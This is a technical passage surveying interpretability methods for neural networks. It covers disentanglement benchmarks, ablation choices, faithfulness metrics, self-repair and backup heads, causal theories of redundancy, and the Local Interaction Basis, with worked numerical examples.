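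The first test gives a score called Cause, the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended. The second gives Iso, the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso}).$$

In Llama2-7B, a 2023 language model, DAS found a subspace for a city's continent, but swapping that subspace also changed the model's answer about the city's timezone 62% of the time. Tests that used only prompts about continents would have missed this, so Huang and colleagues trained a second version of DAS to change one attribute while preserving the rest.

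| Method | Score on new entities (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a swap that did nothing would score about 50%. It would never change the target but would always preserve the rest.

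None of the five supervised methods separated certain pairs of attributes well, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. The methods may have failed, or later layers may work out a city's language from its country. In the second case, changing the country should also change the language, and the Iso score would penalise a good country feature for having its normal effects. Deciding between these explanations requires an assumption about which attributes the model represents separately, which is what the benchmark was meant to reveal.

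The choice of inputs can also enter a feature's definition directly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, return to the task about two people and describe each sentence by three attributes, namely the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. They approximate a component's activation on a sentence as the average over all sentences plus one vector per attribute. The vector for "the right answer is Mary" is

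$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

Both averages run over sentences from this one task. Suppose one entry of the activation averages 4 when the answer is Mary and 0 when it is John, and the two are equally common. The overall average is 2, so that entry of Mary's vector is 4 − 2 = 2. If we add equally many sentences about Anna, for whom the entry averages −1, the overall average falls to 1 and Mary's entry becomes 3, even though the network hasn't changed. Mary's and John's entries still differ by 4, so subtracting one vector and adding the other makes the same edit in both cases. In this example, the edit depends less on the inputs than the individual features do.

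The researcher also chooses the attributes. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from earlier work on this task and call the choice "a crucial modeling decision". Their method produces a vector for any attribute the researcher names, provided the activations contain linear information about it, so it can't reveal that the list is wrong or incomplete. They use the resulting dictionaries of vectors as a standard for judging sparse autoencoders. Some autoencoders trained only on the task's sentences let them edit the attributes about as effectively as the supervised vectors did. This is encouraging, but training an autoencoder on only one kind of sentence also steers it toward features of that kind of sentence.

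### The replacement value

Suppose later layers simply add a neuron's value $a$ to the output, and $a$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across inputs. If we measure damage as the average squared change in the output, the usual replacements in an ablation give:

- zero: $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$
- the mean: $\sigma^2$
- the value on another random input: $2\sigma^2$

If the mean is 3 and the variance is 1, the damage is 10, 1 or 2, so someone ranking neurons by damage could put this one near the top or near the bottom.

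Mean ablation can make a neuron look important even when its variation has no effect. If the neuron's activation $a$ is −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, and later layers square it, the result is always 1. Replacing $a$ with its value on another input therefore changes nothing. But the mean of $a$ is 0, a value it never takes, so mean ablation changes the square to 0.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination they never met in training. In the squaring example, all the damage is spoofing. To reduce it, they replace the part with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

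$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big].$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the part fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. In practice, the constant $a$ starts at the mean and is adjusted by gradient descent.

They compared the methods in GPT-2 Small on the task about two people. For the median attention head or MLP layer, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using a value from another input. The optimal constant can't do more damage than these alternatives, but the size of the gap suggests that most of what earlier ablations measured was spoofing.

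The choice of replacement also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson made a reference ranking by replacing each component's value with the value it takes when the names in the sentence are changed. The ranking from zero ablation correlated with this reference at 0.590, and the ranking from optimal constants at 0.907.

Optimal ablation isn't neutral either. In the network that outputs $u + c$, where $c$ is always 5, replacing $c$ with the best constant, 5, causes no measured damage. Whether that result is right depends on whether one wants to explain the constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a real dispute of this kind about a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings were known. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries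 only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so it places the connection in the circuit, while replacing the connection's value with one from another input leaves the positions intact and so excludes it.

Earlier researchers tested three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, even though the methods replaced values with those from other inputs rather than with zeros. All three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues compared edge-based versions of these methods with the circuit required when values are replaced with those from other inputs, and all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task".

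How a carefully hand-built circuit compares with automatically found ones depends on what replaces the parts outside the circuit. Li and Janson searched automatically for better circuits than the one earlier researchers had found by hand for the task about two people. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual one. With the other replacements, automatic circuits smaller than the manual one had 84 to 85% less loss. Li and Janson count the smaller gap under optimal constants in favour of their method, because the manual circuit came from a thorough study and arguably contains the important parts. Their argument is reasonable but slightly circular, since researchers identified and defended those parts partly by using ablations.

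### The output measure

Suppose the model should answer "Mary", and the logits are 5 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 2 for "the". Ablating one component lowers the logits of both names by 4. "Mary" still leads "John" by 3, so by that measure the component has no effect. But the probability of "Mary" falls from 91% to 27%, and the model now answers "the". The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole distribution before and after, is 1.05; it would be 0 if nothing had changed. The component makes the model more likely to produce a name, and the measure needs to detect that only if producing a name counts as part of the task.

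Accuracy has the opposite weakness. A part can consistently lower the lead from 3 to 2 without ever changing the answer, and accuracy misses this effect, which is why Makelov and colleagues prefer the lead. The result also depends on whether one compares the ablated model's answers with the right answers or with the model's own normal answers. Removing a part that causes mistakes improves the match with the right answers but worsens the match with the normal ones.

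Miller and colleagues show how much such details can change a published result. The manual circuit's faithfulness is the share of the right name's lead that remains after everything outside the circuit is ablated. The original researchers reported 87%. They had ablated whole components, although they described the circuit as connections between components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, which matches that description best, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they used values from other inputs instead of means, and also when they ablated every token position.

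The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives $1.5 / 2.25 = 67\%$. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. The original researchers used the first calculation, and the second gives their circuit substantially higher scores. On some sentences, where the model's lead is presumably close to zero, the percentage ran into the tens of thousands. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

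GPT-2 Small dates from 2019, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the algebra and the compiled example don't depend on the model.

### Features for a purpose, or features of the network

Researchers can respond by writing these choices into the claim. On this relativist view, a subspace is a feature only for a given task, under a given intervention and measure. Joshi and colleagues support a careful version of this view with the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. Likewise, what researchers can discover in a network depends on how they can interact with it. If sentiment and topic always change together in their data, they can't establish which of the two a direction encodes. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to report the whole set of hypotheses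 that their evidence can't distinguish, which the paper calls an equivalence class.

Relativism about features doesn't make every answer equally good. Once somebody has specified the task, the intervention and the measure, the result depends on the network, whatever anyone thinks a feature is. But a relativist can't assume that the result holds beyond those choices. Finding a feature for sentences about two people under mean ablation implies nothing about other sentences. If two teams use different ablations, their results can't straightforwardly confirm or contradict each other. Predicting what a model will do on untried inputs requires a further argument that the feature will still matter there.

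Specifying the hypothesis, inputs and measure doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In the XOR experiments, the researchers fixed the task, the inputs, the test and the score, and thousands of explanations still passed. A pragmatist can accept this if they are all equally useful for predicting and controlling the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* interprets part of the defence of DAS against the charge of illusion in this way, and suggests that clarifying the goals resolves the dispute. But that leaves the critics' question open, because an intervention's usefulness doesn't establish which route the network takes.

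The alternative is to require features to belong to the network and not to an experiment. Requiring an explanation to cover more of what a network does might rule out many candidates, and there is some evidence for this. When researchers trained small networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, though the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates.

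Making a single list of a network's features requires choosing one answer to questions that reasonable people answer differently for different purposes. One is whether to include the positions in the compiled transformer. Another is how much weight to give rare inputs, since an average over ordinary text gives them almost none. The list may also omit distinctions that people care about, for example if a model doesn't separate a country from its language.

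Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and looking for whatever stays the same when conditions change. They cite findings that separately trained autoencoders differ in their individual features, although the subspaces those features occupy are reproducible, and that circuits can keep the same algorithm through training while the components that carry it out change. If this pattern is general, the stable units are coarser than most of what researchers now call features, and may not include individual directions.

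A relativist can run the same checks, such as repeating an experiment with several replacement values and measures, without expecting the results to agree. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

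## Redundant parts and networks that compensate for damage

An ablation can miss parts that the network relies on, even when researchers have settled on a hypothesis, a set of inputs, a replacement value and a measure. Suppose a network outputs $\max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are both copies of the input $x$. If $x = 1$, the output is 1. Setting only one copy to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other copy is still 1. If a feature must be necessary for the output, neither copy is a feature. But setting both to zero lowers the output to 0, so the network must use at least one of them.

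Interchange interventions have a milder form of this problem. Suppose $x$ is 0 or 1, and the proposed algorithm has one variable that stores $x$. An interchange on $a$ alone agrees with the algorithm for three of the four combinations of base and source, but not when the base is 1 and the source is 0, because $b$ keeps the output at 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 75%, compared with 50% for a part that does nothing. Putting both copies in one cell raises the accuracy to 100%, but DAS searches within a single layer and can't do this if the copies are in different layers.

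Other arrangements can also mislead an ablation. In the table below, $x$ is 1 and ablating means setting to zero.

| Network | Normal output | Without $a$ | Without $b$ | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies: $a = x$, $b = x$, output $\max(a, b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup: $a = x$, $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a)$, output $a + b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Erasure: $a = x$, $b = -a$, output $a + b$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
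| Independent cancelling: $a = x$, $b = -x$, output $a + b$ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the backup network, $b$ is zero until something damages $a$, then supplies what is missing. Ablations give the same results here as for two copies, so they don't distinguish the two networks. In the erasure network, removing $a$ has no effect because $b$ then has nothing to erase. Independent cancelling is the reverse of redundancy, since removing either part alone changes the output but removing both does not.

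### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long discussed such cases, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their work to neural networks. Most causal methods in interpretability assume a counterfactual theory of causation. In David Lewis's 1973 version, an event E causally depends on an event C if E occurs when C does and would not have occurred without C.

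In the standard example of this difficulty, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so its breaking depends on neither throw, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. This is overdetermination, and the network with two copies is an example. If Suzy's rock instead breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, Billy's would still have broken it if Suzy hadn't thrown. This is preemption, which corresponds to the backup network.

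Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, simple ablations would find the first part and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup is incomplete, but if it fully compensates for the loss of the first part, simple ablations miss both, as the table shows.

Overdetermination doesn't require exact copies. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to the input of a later unit, which applies the logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. With both neurons active, the unit's value is 0.9997. Removing one lowers it only to 0.982, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. A search that ignored effects below 0.05 would discard both neurons.

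Mueller warns that overlooking such parts could bias what researchers find, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. But he acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the cases researchers had found were of preemption. When several parts promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

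### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first well-known case was found in GPT-2 Small, on the task about two people. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that when the heads that copy the right name (the name movers) are removed, other heads copy it instead. They called these other heads backup name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in GPT-2, where the right name normally leads by 2.57 logits. Ablating all three main name movers changes this lead by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight documented backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the summed effects of ablating each head alone.

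Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

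"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, it ablated one layer by replacing that layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how this changed every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token. In one example, ablating the attention layer at depth 18 made the attention layer at depth 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less after the ablation. At middle depths, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

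Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in individual heads and on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0, and ablation reduces it to zero. If nothing else responded, the logit would fall by 2.0. If it falls by only 0.5, self-repair is $-0.5 - (-2.0) = 1.5$, so three quarters of the loss is made up elsewhere.

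Self-repair occurred for many attention heads in Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens of its training data, and it also occurred in other model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a head that favoured the right token raised that token's logit.

### Repair without a spare part

Some of this repair happens even when no later head or MLP responds. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size, a step called layer normalisation. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the factor falls to a smaller value $S'$ and the step amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda show that, if no later part responds,

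$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the original logit is 20, the head's direct effect is 2.0, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.40 and the second is −2.04, so the logit falls by 1.64 instead of 2.0. The 2% change in scale produces self-repair of 0.36.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this figure inconsistently, in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. In the example with a direct effect of 2.0 and self-repair of 1.5, layer normalisation would contribute 0.60 on the first reading and 0.45 on the second. They treat the figure as a rough indication because such percentages become extreme when the direct effect is small.

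Later neurons account for another portion of self-repair, often because they stop cancelling what the ablated component added. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 1.4. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.6 and self-repair is 1.4. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which one head had its largest direct effects. On more than 40% of them, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's effect. They chose not to give a summary figure for neurons because small changes to the experiment could alter it.

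Neither mechanism involves a spare copy of the ablated head, so high self-repair doesn't show that the network stores the same information twice. A part may have no substitute even when the network seems to compensate well for its loss.

### Compensation in newer models

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from parts that were already opposing the ablated one. They tested four models from 2024 (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the whole effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a series of values, from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to their value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). They then measured how much each of 81 later directions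 contributed to the right answer's lead. The contributions roughly followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

For one neuron in Gemma, on true statements, the fitted values are $\text{own} = -0.33$ and $\gamma = -0.73$. The neuron lowers the right answer's lead by 1.06 in the undamaged model, but by only 0.33 when the main neurons are at their midpoint. This 0.73 difference looks like repair, although the neuron hasn't taken over another neuron's function. Ahmad and colleagues call directions with a negative slope counterweights. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

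A straight line doesn't rule out a backup. In the backup network above, $b$ also rises in a straight line as $a$ falls from 1 to 0, although $b$ contributes nothing before $a$ falls. Better evidence against a backup is that many of the later directions oppose the right answer before any damage. Ahmad and colleagues concede that the line is only an approximation, since a curve predicted the held-out measurements better. They also found negative slopes for seven heads in GPT-2 Small, including five of the documented backups. But they tested only two tasks, one of them in a single small model, which is a narrow basis for claiming that self-repair has one explanation.

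Parts of undamaged models often oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against that of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more. The next layer almost exactly cancelled what the previous one had written along some directions and reinforced it along others.

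GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern. Much of the early work on self-repair used GPT-2, so that work may underestimate how much cancelling occurs in other models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces candidate features and the next layer removes unsuitable ones, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer's output may identify directions that the next layer removes.

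*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for recognising living things in each of four models, then ran the same search on the rest of the network. It found no compact backup circuit, though the search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablating a block in a vision model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to the block's computation. It found compensation that depended on what the ablated block had computed.

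Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied damage to the input, which they regard as related to but distinct from damage to the network. They trained small transformers only on intact number sequences, then deleted or replaced some of the numbers. The models could often still continue the sequence, because a missing number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 can be worked out from the others. In the ten-layer model, restoring activations from the intact sequence mattered most at the damaged positions in the first layer, but at intact positions by the fourth or fifth. Switching off half or all of the attention heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal on average.

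The same shift from damaged to intact positions occurred in language models with up to 32 billion parameters, including the 2026 model Gemma 4, so recovery from damaged input extends to fairly recent models. There is good evidence for repair after ablation in open models from around 2024 with up to about nine billion parameters, but it doesn't show how much of the effect remains in the largest current systems.

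### Measuring direct effects

We could change the definition to require a direct effect on the output instead of a total effect. We measure the direct effect of $a$ in the backup network by holding $b$ at its normal value of 0 and setting $a$ to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so $a$ now counts as used. The dormant $b$ does not count as used, which seems right for the undamaged network.

Measuring direct effects doesn't solve the problem of redundant copies. If two copies $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the output is $\max(a, b)$, removing $a$ while holding $b$ at 1 still leaves the output at 1. The method also misses parts that only prepare information for later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. In a transformer, a part at an earlier token position can't directly affect the next-token prediction, because its information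 has to pass through an attention head first.

Requiring a direct effect also fully counts contributions that never reach the output. In the erasure network, $a$ has a direct effect of 1, even though $b$ always removes $a$'s contribution.

We can also measure a part's effect on a later part instead of on the output. Mueller illustrates the difference with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling toward him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but his survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Similarly, in the erasure network, $a$ changes $b$ and $b$ changes the output, but removing $a$ doesn't change the output.

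Mueller tried this on Pythia-70M, which can continue numbered lists. A previous circuit for this behaviour contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but didn't show how the model computed it. When he measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found features earlier in the network for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. He also found one for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the test data more than the general ability. Counting every local effect would make the list of features enormous, so this option also needs a rule about which later parts matter.

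### Ablating several parts at once

Joint ablation deals with both kinds of redundancy, since removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers the output for two copies and also for a backup. The definition then has to require a minimal set, meaning that restoring any one member would undo the damage. Otherwise we could add the disconnected "blue" neuron to the set and count it as a feature too. Cancelling pairs need different treatment, because removing both members hides what removing either one would reveal. (Methods that decompose a network's weights also have to decide what to do with such pairs.)

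Trying every set would take too much computation. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. The three name movers and their eight backups form a set of eleven, and there are about nine quadrillion sets of that size.

Gong and colleagues avoid this search when part of the set is already known. They remove the known heads, then ablate each remaining head in turn and measure how much its effect has grown. This takes two ablation measurements per candidate, one with the known heads intact and one with them removed.

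They also prove that identifying a backup requires some measurement after damage. Suppose the backup $b$ and a neuron that is always zero have the same outgoing weight. While $a$ is intact, both have an activation of 0, increasing either would raise the output equally, and ablating either changes nothing. No score based on these three facts can distinguish them, even though only $b$ becomes active once $a$ is removed.

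On the task about two people, the method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the undamaged model and 50% for chance. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed. In eight other models, circuits completed with this method outperformed ones completed with random parts.

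The method still needs a starting point. A direct effect can provide one for an ordinary backup, but when two parts are exact copies, neither the direct nor the total effect identifies either of them. Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds a set by repeatedly adding the part with the largest effect. If every individual effect is zero, however, the search has no basis for choosing the first part.

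### Testing whether a part is sufficient

Researchers can also test whether a part is enough to produce an output, rather than whether the output needs it. They run the network on an input that doesn't produce the behaviour, but set one part to the value it takes on an input that does. In the network with two copies, setting $a$ to 1 when $x = 0$ raises the output to 1, so $a$ counts as used. The same is true of $b$.

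But a test of sufficiency misses parts that work only together. If the output is $\min(a, b)$ and both are 0, raising either one alone doesn't change the output. Ablation works well here, because when both are 1, lowering either one to 0 lowers the output to 0.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes these cases as OR and AND gates, with ADDER gates for parts whose effects add up. It finds that methods based on removing information recover AND and ADDER gates completely but miss some or all of each OR gate. Methods based on restoring information recover OR and ADDER gates but have the same problem with AND gates. Mueller therefore recommends using both kinds of intervention and counting a part if either has an effect.

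Both can miss a dormant backup. In the backup network, $b$ is 0 on every ordinary input, so no ordinary input supplies a value that would switch it on. The output would rise if we set $b$ to 1 by hand or took its value from a damaged run. But a rule that allowed these interventions would also admit the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues found, which can change the output only when an intervention gives them a value they never normally have.

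### Holding other parts fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed their account of actual causation partly for cases like the two rocks. Roughly, something is a cause if the effect would depend on it when we hold certain other things fixed. In the case of preemption, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this approach could help decide whether the original layer or the layers that compensate for it are responsible for an output.

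For the backup network, we hold $b$ at 0 and remove $a$, which is also how we measured the direct effect. Measuring a direct effect is the special case where we hold every other part fixed. Halpern and Pearl's approach lets us hold only the backup fixed while other later parts respond, so an early part can still count as used. Similarly, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers in GPT-2 but kept the suspected backups at their normal outputs, and the correct name's lead fell sharply.

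Whether each of two copies counts as a cause depends on the version of the theory. Halpern and Pearl's original account sometimes allows us to set other variables to values they didn't actually have. If we set $b$ to 0, the output depends on $a$, so $a$ is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is $b$. Halpern's later version allows us to hold variables only at their actual values, so neither copy is a cause by itself, but the two together are. The original version therefore suggests that the copies are two features, while the later one suggests that they are one feature stored in two places. The interchange test also treats them as one feature when both copies share a cell.

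This approach handles redundancy better than the others, but researchers still have to choose what to hold fixed, and the number of choices grows as quickly as the number of sets in joint ablation. Holding a part fixed can also put the network in a state it never reaches on its own. In the erasure network, if we hold $b$ at −1 and remove $a$, the output changes from 0 to −1. By this test $a$ is used, but only because we prevented $b$ from responding as it always does.

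Some backups don't require any of these changes, because they are active on other inputs. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2's backup name movers also copy names in more general text, even when the main name movers are intact.

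## Directions chosen by what later layers respond to

Researchers have to decide which parts of a network to test before they can use ablations or interchange interventions. In a second family of definitions, the parts to test are features, defined as directions in activation space that later layers respond to.

Suppose ten ReLU neurons jointly approximate $x^2$. The output weights read a single direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations. The other nine perpendicular directions are by-products of the computation. Activations vary along them, but this variation never reaches the output. A version with three neurons is small enough to work through:

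$$x^2 \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

This is exact for the whole numbers from 0 to 3. When $x = 3$, the activation is (3, 2, 1). The output weights are (1, 2, 2), so the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Scaled to unit length, the weights give the direction (0.33, 0.67, 0.67). Adding (2, −1, 0) to the activation leaves the output unchanged because that vector is perpendicular to this direction.

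Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. For these four inputs, the first is (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), 36 degrees from the direction the network reads. A sparse autoencoder may also miss that direction, because its training doesn't involve the output weights.

If a layer has only one circuit, its output weights show which direction matters to later layers. But a large MLP layer might have 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each function, so each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. If the layer writes its results to a stream with 10,000 dimensions, the results overlap there too, so no row of the output matrix belongs to just one function. An autoencoder trained on the neurons would probably find several directions per function. All of them would be active on the right inputs and look meaningful,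 but few would match the direction that matters.

### Measuring sensitivity

In the squaring network, the derivative of the output with respect to the hidden activation is (1, 2, 2) on every input, which is exactly the direction we want. More generally, let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian of some later layer with respect to the current one on input $x$. A small change $\delta$ to the activation changes the later layer by about $J\delta$, and the average squared size of that change is

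$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 = \delta^\top M \delta, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J].$$

The eigenvectors of $M$ are perpendicular directions, and their eigenvalues rank them by how strongly the later layer responds to a small step along each. In the squaring network, the direction that the output weights read has eigenvalue 9, and every direction perpendicular to it has eigenvalue 0.

Choosing directions that matter to the output requires considering both how sensitive the network is to a direction and how much its activations vary along it. A network can be very sensitive to a direction along which its activations never vary, as with the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues found. Activations can also vary widely along a direction that has little effect on the output. Suppose the output is $0.1a_1 + a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are uncorrelated and have variances of 9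 and 1. PCA ranks $a_1$ first because it accounts for 90% of the variance in the activations. But $a_1$ contributes only $0.1^2 \times 9 = 0.09$ to the variance of the output, while $a_2$ contributes $1^2 \times 1 = 1$.

We can account for both the weights and the coordinates' variances by rescaling each coordinate to a variance of 1 before computing $M$. If $a_1 = 3z_1$ and $a_2 = z_2$, the output is $0.3z_1 + z_2$, and the squared weights are 0.09 and 1, which equal the coordinates' contributions to the output's variance. The ranking now depends on the inputs as well as the weights, because a different set of inputs would give different variances.

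### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned this idea into a method for whole networks. It starts at the last layer and works backwards:

1. In the last layer, subtract the average activation and rotate the coordinates to the principal components.
2. In the layer before it, do the same, but also drop components with almost no variance and rescale the rest to a variance of 1.
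3. On every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to these coordinates. Average $J^\top J$ over the inputs to get $M$.
4. Rotate the coordinates to the eigenvectors of $M$ and drop those with eigenvalues near zero. Multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that more influential features have larger values.
5. Move back another layer and repeat from step 2.

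In the two-coordinate example, the eigenvalues of $M$ are 1.09 and 0, so the method keeps one feature, $0.1a_1 + a_2$, which is the output itself. In a deeper network, the method can also drop a direction that affects the next layer but no later ones, because it measures influence on the next layer's *features*, from which it has already removed everything irrelevant.

Bushnaq and colleagues then drew a graph with an edge between each pair of features in adjacent layers. They measured each edge's strength with integrated gradients, which average a derivative along the path from zero to the actual activation. If the features are the network's own units, they should interact sparsely, so ablating most edges should not affect performance. They used PCA for comparison.

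The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. By a rough count, 14 of the leading PCA features between the attention and MLP layers received input but had no effect on later layers, compared with three features from the new method. But the new features weren't clearly easier to interpret. They needed fewer edges than the PCA features across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three.

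The method did better on five small image classifiers, which sorted pictures into ten classes with an accuracy of about 47%. It always needed fewer edges than PCA. It also found one direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several. In one network, the true category, animal or vehicle, explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. To test whether the rest was noise or served another purpose, Bushnaq and colleagues set each picture's value along the direction to the average for its true category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that later layers treat the direction as a distinction between animals and vehicles, although some gain is unsurprising because the change gives the network part of the answer.

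The method mostly failed on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four features tracked a token's position in the text, and PCA found much the same ones. A random sample of the other features was hard to interpret. With either method, researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the edges if they let the model's prediction loss rise by 0.1, and the new method's advantage over PCA was small and noisy. The advantage was more consistent in a model with only a million parameters, but Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that even a similar improvement in GPT-2 wouldn't have been enough for their purposes.

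### Why sensitivity doesn't settle the basis

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. The three directions 120 degrees apart, which let a plane hold three features, show what goes wrong otherwise. If three later units read directions A, B and C with equal strength, then

$$M = AA^\top + BB^\top + CC^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

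Every direction in the plane has the same sensitivity, 1.5, so $M$ doesn't distinguish A, B and C from any other direction. Even if sensitivity varied by direction, the eigenvectors of $M$ could give us only two perpendicular directions, and we need three.

The same difficulty arises without superposition. Suppose one later unit reads colour and another reads shape, equally strongly and along perpendicular directions. Then $M$ is the identity matrix, and the diagonals between colour and shape are as good a choice of axes as colour and shape themselves. Sensitivity correctly identifies the plane as something the network uses, but not the units within it. (If the variances differed, PCA could pick out some axes, but they would reflect the data.)

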